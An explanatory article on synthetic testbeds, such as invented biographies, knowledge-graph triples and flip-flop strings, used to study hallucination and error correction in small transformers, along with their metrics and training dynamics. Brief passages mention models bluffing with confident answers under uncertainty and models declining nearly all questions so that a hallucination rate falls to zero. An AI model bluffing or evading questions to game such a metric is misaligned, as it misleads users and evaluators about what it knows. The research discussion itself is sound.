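# Small synthetic tasks for studying hallucination and error correction in compact transformers

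## What is a controlled test of hallucination?

In research on language models, a hallucination is an output that asserts something false relative to a stated reference, such as the training facts, a document in the prompt or the rules of a game. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant fluent output unrelated to the source sentence. It now covers almost every kind of false output, and *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) finds no agreed quantitative definition.

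A controlled test replaces text from the internet with artificial data, such as invented biographies, strings of symbols or arithmetic puzzles. A program usually generates the data, so the experimenters know every right answer. They can count every false output and vary one suspected cause of hallucination at a time. The models are compact transformers, with between a few thousand and about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Transformers are the neural-network design behind most current language models. A researcher can train a compact model many times under different conditions, which would cost far too much with a production model. A testbed consists of a synthetic task, its data generator, held-out test data and automatic scoring.

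### Terms from machine learning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss on a birthplace is 0 if the model gives the right town a probability of 1, and log 200, about 5.3, if it spreads its probability evenly over 200 towns. The loss does not measure truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one.

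In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise earlier work on how these layers recall a fact about a person. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the name's final token. The feed-forward layers then act as a key-value store, with the name as the key, and a late attention layer selects the value needed to complete the sentence, such as the birthplace rather than the employer.

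A language model writes text by drawing one token after another from its probabilities. The sampling temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 they are unchanged, and at 0 the model always outputs the most probable token. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 and cut their best model's false answers about its training facts from about 5% to about 1.5%. But the models also produced fewer of the right answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper.

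Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and usually uses most of the data. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as new facts or worked solutions.

### Three causes of a false answer

In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse. The error could have three causes. The model may never have trained on the fact, perhaps because its training text ended before the announcement. It may have trained on the fact without memorising it. Or it may have memorised a false statement from its training text. The answer is the same in each case, but more data would help in the first, a larger model or longer training in the second, and cleaner data in the third.

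Hron and colleagues, who set out these three possibilities, point out that an observer usually cannot tell which one applies without knowing what the model trained on. That information is hard to get for production models. Brunello puts the pretraining data of common small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 billion for all of Wikipedia, and notes that the only way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it questions and check the answers. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) collected hallucinations from 150,000 outputs of 14 models and traced them back to training data, but many of the models' developers do not release their data, which limited the accuracy of the attributions. Fine-tuning after pretraining makes hallucinations even harder to trace.

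Controlling the training data removes most of this guesswork. Hron and colleagues trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form subject, predicate, object (for example, an album, "has track", a song title). They kept some subjects out of training, which let them separate false answers about facts the model never saw from failures to memorise facts it did see. Errors learned from false sources are not counted, because the training set is the reference and a model that repeats a mistake in the graph is scored as correct. They had to split the data by subject rather than by individual fact, since a person's date of birth in the training set would give away their age in the test set.

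The two error rates were far apart, so a single hallucination rate over both sets would have given readers little information. On the smallest version of the data, the largest and longest-trained model still answered about 5% of the training questions falsely, while no model had an error rate below 50% on withheld subjects.

A controlled test can also reintroduce falsehoods in known amounts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give every subject one correct attribute, then draw the attributes at random in a chosen share of the training sequences. They therefore know how often falsehoods appear in a model's training data and can change that frequency.

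Wrong answers can also come from faulty reasoning. Zucchet and colleagues rule this out by using only atomic facts, which cannot be derived from other facts in the data, so a wrong birthplace cannot be the result of a failed deduction. They also test each person with sentence templates that the model has not seen for that person, so that a memorised sentence is not mistaken for knowledge of the fact it contains.

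### False relative to what?

Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher in factual question answering would mark it as true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should specify a reference world before calling an output a hallucination.

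Their reference world W has three parts: a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories, and rules that determine which combinations of the two are admissible. Three further choices turn it into a test:

- The view V(W, x) fixes which part of the world is available to the model for an input x.
- The conflict policy P determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function T(x, c) labels each claim c as true, false or unknown, given W and P.

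An output is then a hallucination if and only if it contains at least one claim that T labels false. Suppose a news article reports quarterly revenue below expectations, and a model writes in its summary that revenue beat expectations. The world is the article, the model's view includes all of it, and the article overrides outside knowledge, so T labels the claim false. For the Nobel question, the world is the official list of winners, and the view is empty because the model can use only its parameters.

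The label "unknown" partly conflicts with older usage. Surveys such as Brunello's divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. If an article says that apples may be green, yellow or red, the reply that all apples are delicious is extrinsic. The formula above would label that claim unknown, and therefore not a hallucination, unless the policy treats every unsupported claim as false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues present their definition as covering earlier ones, but it covers extrinsic hallucinations only with that stipulation. Synthetic worlds mostly avoid this problem because their list of facts is complete, so a birthplace that differs from the listed one is wrong.

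A second difficulty is that the formula Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose does not exclude bluffing. They want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and they set aside bad planning and cases in which training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. But the formula takes only the claims in the output as its input, so a bluff and a sincere mistake both satisfy it. Scoring outputs can establish that a model hallucinated, but to find out why, researchers have to change the training data or examine the model's internal activations.

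No complete W exists for open-ended questions about the real world, so evaluators have to use something bounded instead, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. This is the main reason for building worlds from scratch. The same group has since done so for large models with *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that takes its labels from gridworlds, chess positions and computer-terminal sessions.

The view also separates closed-domain hallucinations, which are false outputs about information in the model's context, from open-domain hallucinations, which are false outputs about facts the model would have to recall from its parameters. The three causes above lead to open-domain errors. In a closed-domain test, the answer is in the prompt, so a missing fact cannot explain the failure.

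In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) built about the smallest closed-domain test possible. Their strings consist of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a single bit, and the bit after a read must equal the bit after the most recent write. In "w 0 i 1 r", the next symbol has to be 0, so a model that outputs 1 has misreported its input.

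Papers on compact transformers use "hallucination" for all of these failures and for some others. Hron and colleagues count answers that match no correct object, Liu, Ash and colleagues study failed retrieval from the context, and Zucchet and colleagues mean overconfident predictions about people who never appeared in training. Zucchet and colleagues judge overconfidence against the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of an ideal model that has the frequency of each answer but no information about the individual. A model that spreads its guess about a stranger's birthplace evenly over 200 equally common towns matches this baseline exactly, so by their definition it does not hallucinate. If the same model has to name one town, 199 out of 200 answers will be false on average, and a count of outputs would record each of them as a hallucination. The two measures differ because the baseline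 measures calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives to statements and the share of them that are true, and a well-calibrated model that is forced to answer will still give many false answers.

Unlike the others, *HalluLens* (Bang et al., 2025) does not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is not hallucinating by this definition.

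These differences can reverse a conclusion about whether longer training reduces hallucination. Hron and colleagues needed 20 or more passes through the data to bring the rate of false answers about training facts close to its minimum, but training that long tended to raise the rate for withheld facts.

### Three senses of error correction

"Error correction" is an equally loose term. In one sense, it means continuing correctly after an error in the input that the model did not make. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) train models on context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings with nested structure, like clauses within a sentence. When given a corrupted opening that breaks the rules, the model has to continue in a way that obeys them, but it does not have to repair or flag the error. Allen-Zhu and Li report that this kind of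 robustness requires errors in the pretraining data.

Revising its own wrong step demands more of a model. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses arithmetic word problems that a model solves in a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the final answer. The typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before the quantities it depends on are available. To make the retry data, the experimenters insert mistakes of this kind into training solutions, each followed by a marker that withdraws it and then a correct step. At test time, the model makes its own mistakes as it generates, called on-policy errors, and is scored on the accuracy of the finished solution.

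A model can also judge whether a step is right without revising anything. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters from scratch to multiply integers and solve Sudoku. They also taught the models to label each proposed step as correct or incorrect. If a model rejects a step, it samples another. Yu and colleagues separately measure how often the models accept incorrect steps and how often they reject correct ones.

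Detecting errors accurately does not guarantee correcting them. Ye and colleagues fitted a detector to a model pretrained on error-free solutions, and it determined with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Using the detector to trigger a retry of the faulty step raised accuracy on a set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on retry data raised it to 95%. The detector's 1% error rate explains part of the shortfall, since a perfect detector, which no real model has, helped considerably more.

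### The main testbeds

The table lists the testbeds that provide most of the evidence, all of which use models trained from scratch. Counts of "non-embedding" parameters exclude the weights that map tokens to vectors. The biographies are based on a dataset of 100,000 invented people from *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Ravfogel and colleagues score their models with probes, which are small classifiers used to predict a property from a model's internal activations, in this case whether a sequence is true.

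The scores are not on the same scale. Liu, Ash and colleagues count any accuracy below 100% on the flip-flop task as a reasoning failure, arguing that small errors compound when a longer computation contains many such steps. There is no comparable threshold for the loss on biographies.

| Testbed | Task | Model | Failure isolated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Recall six attributes of invented people | 8 layers, 44M non-embedding parameters | Confident false predictions about unseen people | Loss on attribute tokens against the no-knowledge baseline |
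| Knowledge graph (Hron and colleagues) | Complete subject, predicate, object | 3.15M to 1.61B non-embedding parameters | False answers about training facts | Match with the objects on record |
| Flip-flop language (Liu, Ash and colleagues) | Recall the last bit written | 6 layers, 19M parameters (baseline) | Failed retrieval from context | Exact accuracy on reads |
| Truth encoding (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Predict attributes in true and corrupted sequences | 1 to 3 attention layers, width 256, no feed-forward layers | No internal distinction between true and false | Probe accuracy on a balanced set |
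| Context-free grammars (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Continue a string under nested rules | GPT-style transformer | Derailment by a corrupted opening | Whether the continuation obeys the grammar |
| Arithmetic with retry data (Ye and colleagues) | Solve word problems step by step | GPT-style transformer | Failure to revise one's own wrong step | Accuracy of the solution |

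## How are the synthetic datasets built?

Two of these testbeds, the synthetic biographies and the knowledge graph, measure how well a model recalls facts. Both break a fact into a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). The biographies describe invented people in English sentences. The knowledge graph holds real facts, which the model receives as triples without any grammar.

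### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the first version of the dataset to find out when a model can answer questions about facts in its training text. Zucchet and colleagues changed it to track a model's knowledge throughout training. Their program first creates a population, 64,000 people by default, and gives each person a unique full name. There are 900 options each for the first and middle names and 1,000 for the last name, which makes 810 million possible combinations.

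The program then draws six independent attributes for each person. The birthplace and current location come from a list of the world's 800 largest cities, the university from the 200 largest universities, the major from 100 subjects and the employer from the 500 most valuable companies. For the birth date, the program draws a year between 1900 and 2100, a month and a day separately, so a few people have a birth date of 31 February.

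Zucchet and colleagues used a large language model to help write 25 sentence templates for each attribute. One birthplace template, for example, produces "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." Each time a person comes up in training, the program writes a new biography by picking one template per attribute, filling it in and shuffling the six sentences. With 20 training templates per attribute and 720 possible orders, each person has about 46 billion possible biographies, so the model almost never receives the same one twice. A default training run contains about 2 million biographies, or 32 per person.

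In every template, the name and the kind of attribute come before the value. "Shanghai is the birthplace of James Frida Zhu" would break this rule, because the model would have to predict "Shanghai" before it had any information about the person. With this ordering, a model that has stored every fact can reach zero loss on the values. Experimenters can also measure recall directly from next-token predictions, without first fine-tuning the model to answer questions.

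The program reserves the remaining five templates for each attribute for testing, and chooses a different five for each person. The model therefore trains on every template, but never on the pairs of person and template used in the test. If the same five templates were missing from everyone's training biographies, a wrong answer might only mean that the wording was unfamiliar.

Shuffling the sentences affects how a model stores a fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's basic version, each person had one biography with the sentences in a fixed order, and the name appeared only in the first sentence. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these texts, and it learned to predict the first token of each attribute's value with over 99% accuracy. But probes on the model's activations could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's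 name was due. The model had linked the employer to the combination of details in the preceding sentences, such as the person's birth date and university. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

### Attribute loss and the no-knowledge baseline

Zucchet and colleagues measure recall mainly by the attribute loss. They sum the cross-entropy loss over the tokens of each attribute value, then average these sums over the six attributes and over the biographies. They do not average over tokens because most of the tokens in a long name are easy to predict once the first few are in place. Suppose a model has not learned which university a person attended, so that the first token of a five-token name has a loss of 5.3 and the rest have almost none. Averaging over tokens would give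 about 1.1 and make the model's recall look much better than it is.

Attribute accuracy is the share of values for which the model predicts every token correctly. Scoring only the first token would overstate accuracy. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, always guessing the most common first token is right for 37% of universities, presumably because so many names begin with "University". Zucchet and colleagues use attribute accuracy as a proxy for how well the model would answer questions after fine-tuning, but they rely more on the loss, which changes more steadily during training.

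To interpret the loss, they compare it with the no-knowledge baseline, which equals the entropy of the attribute's values, where p(v) is the frequency of value v:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

For an attribute with K equally common values, the baseline loss is ln K, or about 5.3 nats for the 200 universities (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The average over all six attributes is higher, about 6.8 nats, mainly because there are so many possible birth dates. A model whose loss on the people in its training data is below this baseline must have stored something about them as individuals.

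For people who never appeared in training, a loss above the baseline can show that the model is confidently inventing answers. Suppose it gives 90% probability to one wrong university and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 199. The loss is then −ln(0.1/199), or about 7.6. The model's top guess will be right for about one in 200 of these people, but the average loss still rounds to 7.6. Milder overconfidence gives a lower loss, 6.0 if the wrong university gets 50% and 5.4 if it gets 10%.

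No prediction about strangers can have a lower average loss than the baseline. If the model's probabilities are q(v), its expected loss is H plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. This divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

The mismatch can also arise without overconfidence. At the start of training, a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 on every token, because it has not yet learned which words name universities. To help distinguish the two cases, Zucchet and colleagues also report the average probability of the model's top prediction and the entropy of its predictions for 16,000 held-out people. An overconfident model has a higher top probability and lower entropy than an untrained one.

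### The knowledge graph

Hron and colleagues took their facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. They wrote each fact as a string, with a special marker before the subject, predicate and object. To test a model, they supplied the subject and predicate and had it complete the object.

With this format, the model doesn't have to learn English grammar or recognise different phrasings of a fact. But memorising is harder, because most triples have little in common and learning one helps little with the next. Each triple appears once per pass through the data, whereas ordinary text repeats well-known facts many times.

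Hron and colleagues also trained hallucination detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether an answer from the language model is false. They divided the subjects into three sets according to which of the two systems trained on them:

- The fully visible set trains both the language model and the detector. It has about 556 million triples, and most experiments use a 1% or 10% sample.
- The partially visible set trains only the language model, and has up to 1.6 million triples.
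- The invisible set trains neither, and has 19,311 triples.

The partially visible set is used to test the detector on facts that only the language model has trained on. If the detector had trained on them too, it could have memorised the right answers, and a high score would not prove that it can recognise a false answer to a new question.

Many questions in the graph have several right answers, such as the tracks on an album. If seven tracks of a ten-track album were in the training data and the other three in the test data, a model could correctly name one of the seven and still be marked as hallucinating, because the test list would not include it. Hron and colleagues therefore kept all objects for the same subject and predicate in one set, and they count an answer as correct if it matches any of them. They also removed every subject-predicate pair with more than 20 objects, because some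 had hundreds and would have been hard to evaluate.

### Atomic and derivable facts

When one fact determines another, a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact being tested. In Allen-Zhu and Li's original biographies, the city where a person works depends entirely on the employer's headquarters. Models fine-tuned to answer questions did worst on the city, because they had tied it to the company instead of the person. Guessing baselines also differ between the two facts. Many of the companies are in New York, so always guessing the most common first token is right about 15% of the time for the city but only 1.5% of the time for the employer. An experimenter who overlooked this difference could wrongly conclude that models recall work cities better than employers. Zucchet and colleagues removed the city's dependence on the employer from their version.

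Held-out data also causes problems when it includes facts the model can derive from its training data. In *A Controlled Study for Memorization and Emergence of Relational Semantics in LLMs*, which appeared without peer review, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented family relations. For some families, the text gave both directions of each relation, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For others, it gave only one. In the best settings, the models answered over 95% of questions about the missing directions correctly, but accuracy fell below 5% when the training data grew to 200,000 families. An experimenter who withheld only the reverse facts would therefore underestimate how often a model gives false answers about things it cannot work out.

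Hron and colleagues split their data by subject, but this does not fully prevent the problem, because A and B are different subjects. Their best models correctly answered nearly half of the questions about withheld subjects, so many of those facts must have been possible to infer or guess. The biographies avoid the problem by drawing every attribute at random.

Regularities in the data can also inflate estimates of memory. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on random triples with exactly one object for each subject and relation. They then added symmetric relations, which hold in both directions, and relations that follow from two others. The models could reproduce more of these structured triples than random ones, so counting every triple as a separate fact would overestimate how many independent facts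 a model can hold.

### Frequency, exposures and paraphrases

By default, Zucchet and colleagues sample all people equally often. In other experiments, they use a power law, so the i-th person appears with probability proportional to i^(−α). An α of 0 gives equal frequencies, and an α of 1 gives Zipf's law, under which a few people dominate the data, as famous people do in real text.

When some people appear in the training data more often than others, a model's score depends on how often each person appears in the test. Under Zipf's law with 64,000 people, the 1,000 most common account for about 64% of the biographies. A model that had memorised only those 1,000 would score 64% if the test followed the training frequencies, and less than 2% if it included everyone equally. The higher score could lead an experimenter to believe that the model had learned most of the population. Zucchet and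 colleagues test everyone equally often. Results from training only on equal frequencies may not hold for rare facts. In a run of 2 million biographies, the rarest person would appear about three times under Zipf's law, compared with about 30 times under equal sampling.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies. They call each appearance of a fact in training an "exposure", whatever its wording, so one pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. They estimated that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit after 100. With too few exposures, an experimenter might blame false answers on the model's limited capacity when the model only needed more training. Basareh and colleagues allowed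 up to 40,000 exposures and searched extensively for good training settings. They argue that short training and limited tuning explain why earlier studies found that the number of facts a model can store grows only in proportion to its size.

Training a model on a fact in only one wording can leave it unable to retrieve that fact in any other form. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained their 124-million-parameter model on the biographies and then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. With one fixed biography per person, it answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it answered 96.6% correctly. The model had memorised the text in both cases, so the low score does not show that it failed to store the facts. In an experiment on hallucination, a false answer can therefore come from a failure to retrieve a fact as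 well as from a gap in memory.

### Held-out entities and the option to abstain

In Zucchet and colleagues' data, each held-out person has a new full name made from parts that appear in training names. With 64,000 people in training, each first name belongs to about 70 of them. If the held-out names were made of tokens that never occurred in training, a model might become less confident merely because the tokens were new. The experimenters could then wrongly conclude that the model can tell when it has no information about a person.

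Researchers can be sure that an invented name is new to a model if they train it from scratch, but they can't be sure with a model that is already pretrained. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses pretrained models, a program generates names from the letter-pair statistics of real ones and discards any that match an existing entity. The paper still describes the resulting claims only as unfamiliar, because the models' training data cannot be fully inspected.

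The biographies and triples never include the phrase "I don't know", so a model trained only on them cannot decline to answer (abstain) in words. It has to guess when asked about people who are not in its training data, so experimenters must judge its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to answers rather than from a count of false answers.

Adding an abstention option can also distort the results, because models may choose it for reasons other than uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested three large language models on logic problems with an extra answer option, normally "Unknown". When the random word "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", the models still chose it in over 30% of cases on one dataset and 14–21% on another. Treating every such choice as a sign of uncertainty would therefore overestimate how often models abstain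 because they are uncertain. A test of abstention needs a control in which the extra option is meaningless.

A model that declines to answer can still make false claims in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks language models about concepts that do not exist. In a manual check of 64 replies in which models abstained, 17% contained false information about related concepts. This is less of a problem with short, fixed answers such as those in the biographies, because the scorer can compare the whole output with the record.

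### Hallucination rate, precision and recall

Hron and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of generated objects that match none of the objects recorded for that subject and predicate. Precision is 1 minus this rate. To measure recall, they sample 16 answers to each question, compute the proportion of recorded objects that appear at least once, and average over all questions.

A model can have a hallucination rate of 0 and still omit most of the correct answers. At a sampling temperature of 0, for example, a model gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt about a ten-track album. If that answer is a correct track, the model's hallucination rate is 0 and its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 10%. Another model that gives 14 correct answers and 2 invented ones, and covers eight of the tracks, has a hallucination rate of 12.5% and a recall of 80%. The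 first model is better if they are compared only by hallucination rate.

Recall can also mislead because the number of samples is fixed. A flawless model that picks each of the ten tracks with equal probability covers only about 81% of them on average in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9^16). When a question has only one right answer, recall can instead make a model look better than it is. A model that gives the right answer just 10% of the time has the same 81% chance of producing it at least once in 16 attempts, even though 90% of its answers are false, so precision and recall are informative only together.

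A model that can abstain can lower its hallucination rate even more easily. The table shows three ways a model that has memorised 60 of 100 facts might answer questions about them.

| Behaviour | Correct | False | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Declines only when it has not memorised the fact | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Declines all but five questions | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0% |

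The choice of questions can hide the difference between the last two rows. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented subjects, for which any specific answer must be false. It defines the hallucination rate as hallucinations divided by the sum of hallucinations and refusals. This measure works for comparing how readily models make things up, but a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score of 0. *PhantomBench* also includes real concepts, both common and rare, to check whether models abstain selectively.

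*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the responses of instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters into four outcomes. Answering an answerable question is a true commitment, and declining it is a false abstention. Answering an unanswerable question is a false commitment, and declining it is a true abstention. The scheme scores only whether the model answers, so a wrong answer to an answerable question still counts as a true commitment. A full account of hallucination has to record those wrong answers separately.

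Synthetic data makes it easy to label questions as answerable, but "answerable" can mean either that the fact was in the training data or that the model has memorised it. If a model was trained on someone's birthplace but failed to memorise it, declining the question is a false abstention under the first definition and a true one under the second. Checking whether a fact was in the training data requires only the training set, but checking whether the model memorised it requires a separate test of recall, such as the attribute loss for that person.

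## When in training do invented facts appear?

A model trained on the biographies begins to give confident false answers about people it hasn't seen at about the time it begins to recall facts about the people in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues found this by training a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters from scratch and testing it at many points during training. When they then fine-tuned the model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it had stored about the old ones.

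### Three phases of learning

The attribute loss falls, plateaus, and then falls again. In a very short first phase, it drops to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learns which values each attribute can take and how often they occur. For example, the model learns that a sentence about someone's education ends with the name of a university. The loss then stays at the baseline for a long time, and the model gets almost no attribute values right. In the last phase, the loss falls below the baseline as the model gradually links individual people to their attributes.

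The length of the plateau grows almost in proportion to the number of people, for populations from 4,000 to 256,000. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The weights may be near a saddle point, where the loss surface is almost flat and training is slow. Or the model may need several biographies of the same person before it has enough evidence that the attributes belong to that person. This growth supports the second explanation, because doubling the population halves how often each person appears.

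The same phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention layers. The main experiment used five random seeds, but most of the others used only one.

### The recall circuit

During the plateau, the loss hardly changes while the attention layers form the recall circuit, which carries a stored fact from the name to the point where the model must output it. Until then, the correction that follows a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the feed-forward layers at the name. Zucchet and colleagues propose that this is why learning stalls.

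They tested the idea with an experiment called attention patching. An attention pattern sets how much each position draws from the positions before it. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved copies produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else, including its feed-forward layers.

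The new model learned faster when the attention patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained model's. At that stage, the reference model's attention went mainly to the words that indicate the kind of attribute. Those words are enough to predict the general distribution of birthplaces but carry no information about the person.

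Direct measurements fit this account. Attention to the name, measured at the position just before the attribute value, rises throughout the plateau. The attention that combines the parts of a name forms within a few hundred steps, so retrieving the stored fact seems to be the slow part. These measurements are only correlational, since a large attention weight has no effect if the vector it carries is close to zero. Patching provides stronger evidence because it tests the effect of changing the attention patterns, but it replaces them all at once, so it doesn't isolate a single circuit.

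### Unequal frequencies and warm-up

If a circuit that forms on a few people also works for everyone else, showing the model some people more often should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues varied the exponent α of the power law that sets how often each person appears. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Larger values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the people it saw most often.

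Unequal frequencies slow the last phase, however, because the rarest people seldom appear. The best distribution therefore depends on how much of training the plateau would otherwise take. The best distribution is more unequal when there are more people or fewer training steps.

A warm-up avoids this trade-off by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.92% accuracy. To check how much of the benefit came from concentrating on fewer people, Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on only 83,000. It got 97.72% of their attributes right, which amounts to 63.26% over the full 128,000, so the warm-up did much more than limit how many people the model had to learn. They describe the result as preliminary and specific to this task.

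### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues found that the loss on the 16,000 held-out people matches the no-knowledge baseline during the plateau. Soon after the plateau ends, the loss on held-out people rises above the baseline, while the loss on trained people falls below it. The model also assigns a higher probability to its top prediction for held-out people, so the higher loss reflects overconfidence.

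The recall circuit may explain when invented facts appear. During the plateau, the model's prediction hardly depends on the name, so it makes the same well-calibrated guess for people in the training data and people outside it. Once the prediction depends on the name, a new name made of familiar parts can partly match several stored names and retrieve their attributes. Zucchet and colleagues do not establish which people in the training data influence the answer about a given unfamiliar person.

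The model is still less confident about people who were not in its training data than about people who were. For people it has not seen, its top prediction has a lower probability on average, and its probabilities are more spread out. A detector could therefore use the model's outputs to help tell whether a person was in the training data.

But the published difference is between two group averages, and confidence in the two groups may overlap a lot. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of answers about people in the training data and 20% of answers about people outside it. If the questions are split evenly between the groups, 18% of the accepted answers will be about people outside the training data, and nearly all of those will be false. The gap also reflects whether a person was in the training data rather than whether the answer is true. A model may have low confidence about someone who appeared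 only a few times in training and still answer correctly. Equal sampling probably makes the gap look clearer than it would be in ordinary text.

Lower confidence does not prevent false answers by itself. At a sampling temperature of 0, the model outputs its top prediction whether the probability is 30% or 95%, so someone has to add a threshold or teach the model to abstain. Zucchet and colleagues also suggest that the gap could shrink as the number of people grows, because the stored names would become harder to tell apart, but they saw no marked change when they gradually enlarged the population.

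### Fine-tuning on new people

Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on 64,000 people for 16,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on new people only. Within a few hundred steps, the loss on the original people had risen steeply, but the model had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. The model learned the new facts only after much longer fine-tuning.

The model kept some knowledge of the original people, since its accuracy on them stayed above zero even when its loss on them was close to the no-knowledge baseline. This can happen because the loss is an average, so confident errors about some people can offset correct predictions about others.

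Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, did not prevent the initial drop, but it helped the model recover some of the lost facts and left it with a smaller loss on them at the end.

The damage depended on the people being new. In another run with 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pretraining, the model recalled about half of the less common people's attributes. Further training on these people raised that to nearly 70% without the rapid collapse, so neither the extra training nor the narrower data was enough to cause the collapse.

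Attention patterns stayed very stable during fine-tuning, which suggests that the forgetting did not come from new names disrupting the recall circuit and leaving the stored facts intact but out of reach. A network with no attention also showed the same rapid forgetting, slow learning and partial benefit from replay when it was fine-tuned on new pairs. This network had one hidden layer of 256 units and had first learned to map 8,192 random vectors, standing in for names, to 30 possible values.

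This kind of forgetting can therefore happen without a change in attention, and such a change is unlikely to be the main cause in the biography model. The more likely cause is that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers. Results from the small network cannot prove this, because two systems can produce similar curves for different reasons.

Zucchet and colleagues also argue that a model's overconfidence about people it hasn't seen in training slows its learning of new facts, because training must first undo the wrong guesses. None of their experiments varies overconfidence on its own, so this remains a hypothesis.

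### New facts in pretrained models

A year earlier, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found related damage in PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They used real facts, so they first had to estimate which ones the model had already learned. They asked each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

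They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions that differed in their share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm to its test accuracy. As it learned more of them, its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion. When every fine-tuning fact was unknown, the model at its best point answered 95.6% of the test questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. After 50 passes, it answered only 55.8%.

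In the PaLM 2-S experiments, "hallucination" means a false answer to a question the model could previously answer, whereas in the biography experiments it means overconfidence about people who were not in the training data. The biography model also lost old facts before it had learned new ones, while PaLM 2-S lost them as it learned the new ones. The experiments differ in model, data and measure of performance, so it is not clear which of these explains the difference in timing.

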